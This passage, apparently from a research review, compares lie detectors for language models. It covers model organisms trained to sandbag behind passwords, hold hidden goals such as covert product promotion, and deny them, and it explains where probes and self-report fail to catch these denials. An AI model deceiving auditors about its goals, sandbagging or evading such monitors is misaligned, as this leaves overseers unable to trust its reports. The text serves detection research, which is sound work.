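| Password Lock | Perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
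| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and deny it | None beyond the behaviour |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word without saying it | The training data never contained the word, but the hints identify it |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction and deny being able to decode it | The models follow instructions whose decoded text was never in the training data |
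| Soft Trigger | Answer badly when the prompt contains a phrase of a certain kind | They also react to phrases that were not in the training data |
| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | The assumption appears in new tasks where gender matters |

Taboo, Secret Side Constraint and Soft Trigger have some evidence behind them, but it doesn't rule out a habit. A Taboo model could learn which hints go together without representing the secret word, and a Soft Trigger model could learn to react to a group of related phrases. Cooney and colleagues consider Gender Secret the strongest of the seven, although their own tests suggested that the model's belief was less stable than its developers thought.

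Some of the doubt comes from the underlying model. Many of these families use Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney and colleagues found that its ordinary version confesses to things it wasn't trained to do. It falsely answered "yes" to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives, reward and training. On questions about four AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model can't report accurately on itself, its denials and confessions aren't reliable labels.

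The researchers' own 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, covered seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, praising themselves in comparisons with other assistants, and getting mathematics wrong when the question is in English. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the original model's responses under that prompt, and had another model make small corrections. They then fine-tuned the original model on the corrected responses without the prompt, so that it learned to behave as if the prompt were there.

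To test the detectors, the researchers asked each model about its hidden behaviour and about behaviours it didn't have. For instance, they asked a model that secretly assumed the user was a woman whether it knew the user's gender, age or hair colour. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

For comparison, they tested the detectors on lies that came from prompts. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. On this test, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

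The table gives median scores for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The Apollo probe learns from factual statements placed after prompts telling the model to be honest or deceptive. The other two are the probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" and the classifier that uses 50 unrelated questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
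|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that reads the model's reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, partly because of how the researchers selected those lies. The judge also depends on having reasoning to read. On prompted lies, it scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without reasoning first.

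Cooney and colleagues retrained the detectors for each of the 13 models, so outdated probes don't explain the drop. To look for the cause, they prompted the original Qwen 3.5 model with the Gender Secret instructions instead of fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they failed on this kind of lie whether or not the model had been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning lowered its score.

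Fine-tuning could have weakened the probe's signal without weakening the belief, or it could have left the model with a weaker belief to contradict. The prompted model has the user's gender in its input, so it almost certainly represents it. The fine-tuned model had to learn the gender during training, and may have learned the denial better than the gender itself. In that case, the probe would be right not to flag some of the denials counted as misses.

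### Larger probes on the same models

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on the same kind of model. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, which they labelled mostly by checking the model's last reply against evidence earlier in the transcript.

Their most complex probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model and every token of the last exchange. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the axial probe has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 5,000 per layer for a linear probe.

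For the main experiment, the researchers used seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had built from Qwen 3.6, plus one they built themselves. They asked each model whether it had a certain hidden goal, which was sometimes its own and sometimes another model's. A model can give the same denial in both cases, but it is lying only if the goal is its own. The researchers then removed the model's written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much higher the probe scored the answer "Yes" than "No".

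The next table shows the results. The self-report column is the baseline, which uses only the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no". The last column gives the probe's results when the test is repeated after an example of the hidden behaviour has appeared in the transcript.

| Model's hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false-alarm rate | Self-report AUROC | Probe AUROC after an example |
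|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Gets English mathematics questions wrong | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
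| Promotes Bird Labs to some users | 0.997 | 94% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight models, but it caught only about 40% of the lies in the median model when the threshold allowed 2% of honest answers to trigger it. Self-report did about as well on both measures, so in most of these models the probabilities of "yes" and "no" separated lies from honest denials as well as a probe with millions of parameters did.

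### The same denial, with and without a goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues built the Bird Labs model to have a goal with enterprise customers but not with free customers. Its system prompt ends by stating which kind of customer the user is. With enterprise customers, the model recommends renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, from a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies that this is its goal. With free customers, it behaves like the original model. On held-out questions about GPUs, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free customers.

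The model told both enterprise and free customers that it did not have the goal. On denials to enterprise customers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and flagged 94%. On denials to free customers, its AUROC was 0.745 and it flagged 2%. A probe that had only learned to recognise questions about Bird Labs, or the wording of a denial, would have flagged both groups. The result is consistent with the probe responding to whether the model has the goal at that moment, although an AUROC above 0.5 for free customers suggests that it also picks up something else.

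So an auditor who questioned this model as a free customer would get denials that were true in that conversation and learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers. The shop's assistant might likewise draw on its knowledge that the phone lacks 5G when an engineer asks, but answer out of habit when a customer does.

Training may have made the Bird Labs lies unusually easy to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave a copy of the model the secret instructions and trained the new model to reproduce that copy's word probabilities, in both its reasoning and its answers. The trained model may therefore lie much as a model with the instructions in its prompt does, and detectors work best on prompted lies.

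### Why the maths model was hard to catch

The probe did worst on the model that deliberately fails mathematics questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it in a conversation without mathematics. In its reasoning, it tends to describe what it was "trained" to do, whereas other models describe what they do or know. An activation oracle, the kind of tool that Anthropic used on the model that kept writing 48, also did worst on this model, with an AUROC of 0.80.

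They then placed a mathematics question and the model's own wrong answer before the question about its goal, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Missing belief could explain the lower figure. If the model believed it had the goal in 30% of its denials, and the probe's AUROC was 0.93 on those and 0.5 (chance) on the rest, the measured AUROC would be 0.3 × 0.93 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.63. The 30% is an illustration, since nobody measured how often the model held the belief.

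The probe improved on all eight models after an example, including those it had already classified well. This doesn't prove that the belief was missing before. The example may have cued information the model already had, or given it new evidence about its own behaviour. However, on nearly all the new problems that Cooney and colleagues gave them, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. Both findings could be right if the model represents its goal while solving a problem but not when discussing itself.

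Concluding that a belief was missing because a detector failed also brings back the circularity problem, since every failure then counts as a success. The researchers supported that conclusion with the oracle and the added example, but a behavioural test would be stronger. They could ask the model to predict its scores on a mathematics exam in English and in Spanish, without showing it any problems, and see whether the predictions differ.

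### Lies without a planted goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that didn't depend on planting a goal. In one experiment, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered with the same letter ten times out of ten, which is good evidence of what it believed. They added a hint that changed the model's answer, then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. From the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model upwards, both the axial probe and self-report separated true replies from false ones almost perfectly. With its threshold set on separate training data, the probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies on the larger models, with false alarms on at most 7% of honest answers.

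The other experiment used models from Chinese developers, which sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. The researchers put 90 open-ended questions to five Qwen models and Kimi K3, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate from 0 to 100 how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. They kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. With a follow-up question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen, where AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

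This result is good evidence against a fully distorted belief in the larger models. If a model had come to believe the official account, a lie detector should miss its false answers because they would look sincere. However, the judge checked only whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed otherwise. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so a probe could have separated truthful from false answers partly by topic. On the smallest model, poor scores could mean that the probe failed or that the model never knew the facts.

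### What accounts for the disagreement

Some of the apparent conflict between the two studies of hidden goals comes from their emphasis on different measures. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. In the median model, the axial probe caught 40% of lies with 2% false alarms, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. That is not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65, although the two studies set their thresholds on different data.

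Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared AUROCs on the seven models they shared with Cooney and colleagues. The median was 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the axial probe, but on the maths model the axial probe scored 0.70 and the Did-You-Lie probe about 0.74. The axial probe's larger network explains part of the gap in medians, since simple linear probes trained on the same new data reached medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The rest could come from the training data, the questions or the honest answers used for comparison. In these tests, the axial probe also read activations with the model's written reasoning still in place, and that reasoning mentioned the hidden goal.

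Cooney and colleagues also averaged over versions based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only Qwen 3.6. In the earlier belief tests, the Gender Secret models built on Qwen 3.6 used their trained assumption more often than those built on Qwen 3.5. If the Qwen 3.5 models more often lacked the belief, including them would lower any conflict detector's score.

A detector can also learn something that merely tends to go with lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compared eight earlier probes, including the Did-You-Lie probe, on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.90 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.33, so the probe tended to rate true answers as more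 likely to be lies than false ones.

One test from this paper separates truth from instruction-following. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supply either "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC was 0.14, so it usually scored the wrong answer as more truthful. Every other earlier probe was also below chance, except one whose scores are usually inverted. A new probe trained on examples where the prompt demanded the wrong answer avoided the problem.

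Reward training could create the same problem. It makes the shop assistant's false "yes" both the most likely answer and the one that training encouraged, so a probe that had learned to detect unlikely or disobedient answers might clear the false "yes" and flag an honest "no". One test gives some reassurance about the Did-You-Lie probe. The researchers used a prompt with examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers to make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. The probe still scored 1.00, while a probe trained in the same way as Apollo scored 0.40. However, unlike reward training, the prompt didn't change the model's parameters.

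### None of these lies is known to come from reward

The 13 models from Cooney and colleagues and all seven families in their survey learned from example responses. The Bird Labs model learned to copy a model with secret instructions. The hints and the characters came from prompts, and the study of political answers doesn't identify which stage of training produced those answers. These tests measure how well detectors find several kinds of lie, which may not include the kind that reward produces.

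The one exception that Cooney and colleagues list is the closed model with the secret goal of exploiting reward models, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training included some reinforcement learning. It also exploited flaws that its training hadn't covered, which is good evidence of a real goal, but its developers had deliberately given it that goal. An assistant that drifts toward saying "yes" because customers like it hasn't been deliberately given a goal in this way.

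Research on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, comes closer to the question. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Taufeeque and colleagues and one by Bergen and colleagues, that use probes to detect it in programming tasks. Detecting that a program cheats its tests doesn't show what the model believed when it claimed that the program worked, which such a study would also need to establish.

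### Which check catches which kind of falsehood

The three explanations call for different checks, and all but conflict detection can work without reading the model's beliefs.

| Explanation | Check that can expose the false claim | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing lie | Conflict detection | Evidence that the model knew the truth in that conversation |
| Habitual misreport | Comparing claims with the evidence, and comparing claim rates where the truth is known and unknown | Questions with true, false and missing answers |
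| Distorted belief | Outside facts, and comparison with the model before reward training | An independent source, or a saved copy of the earlier model |

If the assistant is knowingly lying, the maths model suggests putting the relevant behaviour into the conversation before looking for a conflict. The shop could show the assistant its own sales conversation and then ask whether it told the truth. The tester should use honest answers from the same model in the same setting to set the threshold, since small choices in setting it can greatly change the result. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce the published result for the Apollo probe and found that its code calculated the threshold differently from the description. After they corrected this, the share of lies the probe caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

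To test for habits, a tester needs only the assistant's claims and the data sheets. The marketplace test by Liang and colleagues already works this way. It counted claims about features that the assistant's table listed as present, absent or not specified. If a tester had checked only the present features, reward training would have seemed to improve the assistants, because they claimed those features more often afterwards. The problem shows up only in claims about the other two groups. A seller who lies whenever it helps a sale could produce similar rates, but in either case the shop knows that the assistant's "yes" is weak evidence.

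Bottman and Oblomkov found the same problem in their Datalog experiments. In every run that rewarded unproved claims, including the collapsed ones, the model still answered DERIVABLE on at least 97.5% of new problems where that was right. Testing only those problems would have made the model look nearly perfect, because the collapse showed up only on problems where the opposite answer was right.

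A distorted belief is the hardest to detect by examining the model alone, because the model's statements, its behavior and the probe results may all agree. The shop would have to check the phone itself or ask the manufacturer. If no outside source is available, it can ask the version of the assistant saved before reward training the same questions and have a person check the answers that differ. A difference doesn't show which version is right, since reward training can also correct mistakes, but it reduces the number of answers the person has to check.

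The version of a model from before reward training can reveal things that outside facts can't. In one experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer a school mathematics problem or say "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward. Before reward training, it was right on 70% of the training problems it answered. In the runs that collapsed, the trained model answered at most a fifth of new problems. A mathematics textbook can't show whether a particular model's "I don't know" is true, but the earlier results suggest that this model could have solved many of these problems. The comparison is only a guide, because training may also have damaged the model's ability.

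These checks can be combined. Suppose 80 of the shop's 100 false claims can be checked against data sheets, and those 80 have the same mixture of explanations as the whole set. Comparing them with the sheets would expose all 80, whether they were lies, habits or distorted beliefs. The conflict detector would then be needed only for the remaining 20. It would flag about 8 and miss 12, nearly all of them habits or distorted beliefs.

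Conflict detectors matter most when no such record exists, as with claims a model makes about its own goals. Even an honest answer may not help, because Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model to pursue a harmful goal without being aware enough of the goal to report it. An auditor can still check what the model does. The Bird Labs model denied its goal to everyone who asked, but anyone who asked it 159 GPU questions as an enterprise customer and counted its recommendations would have found the goal.
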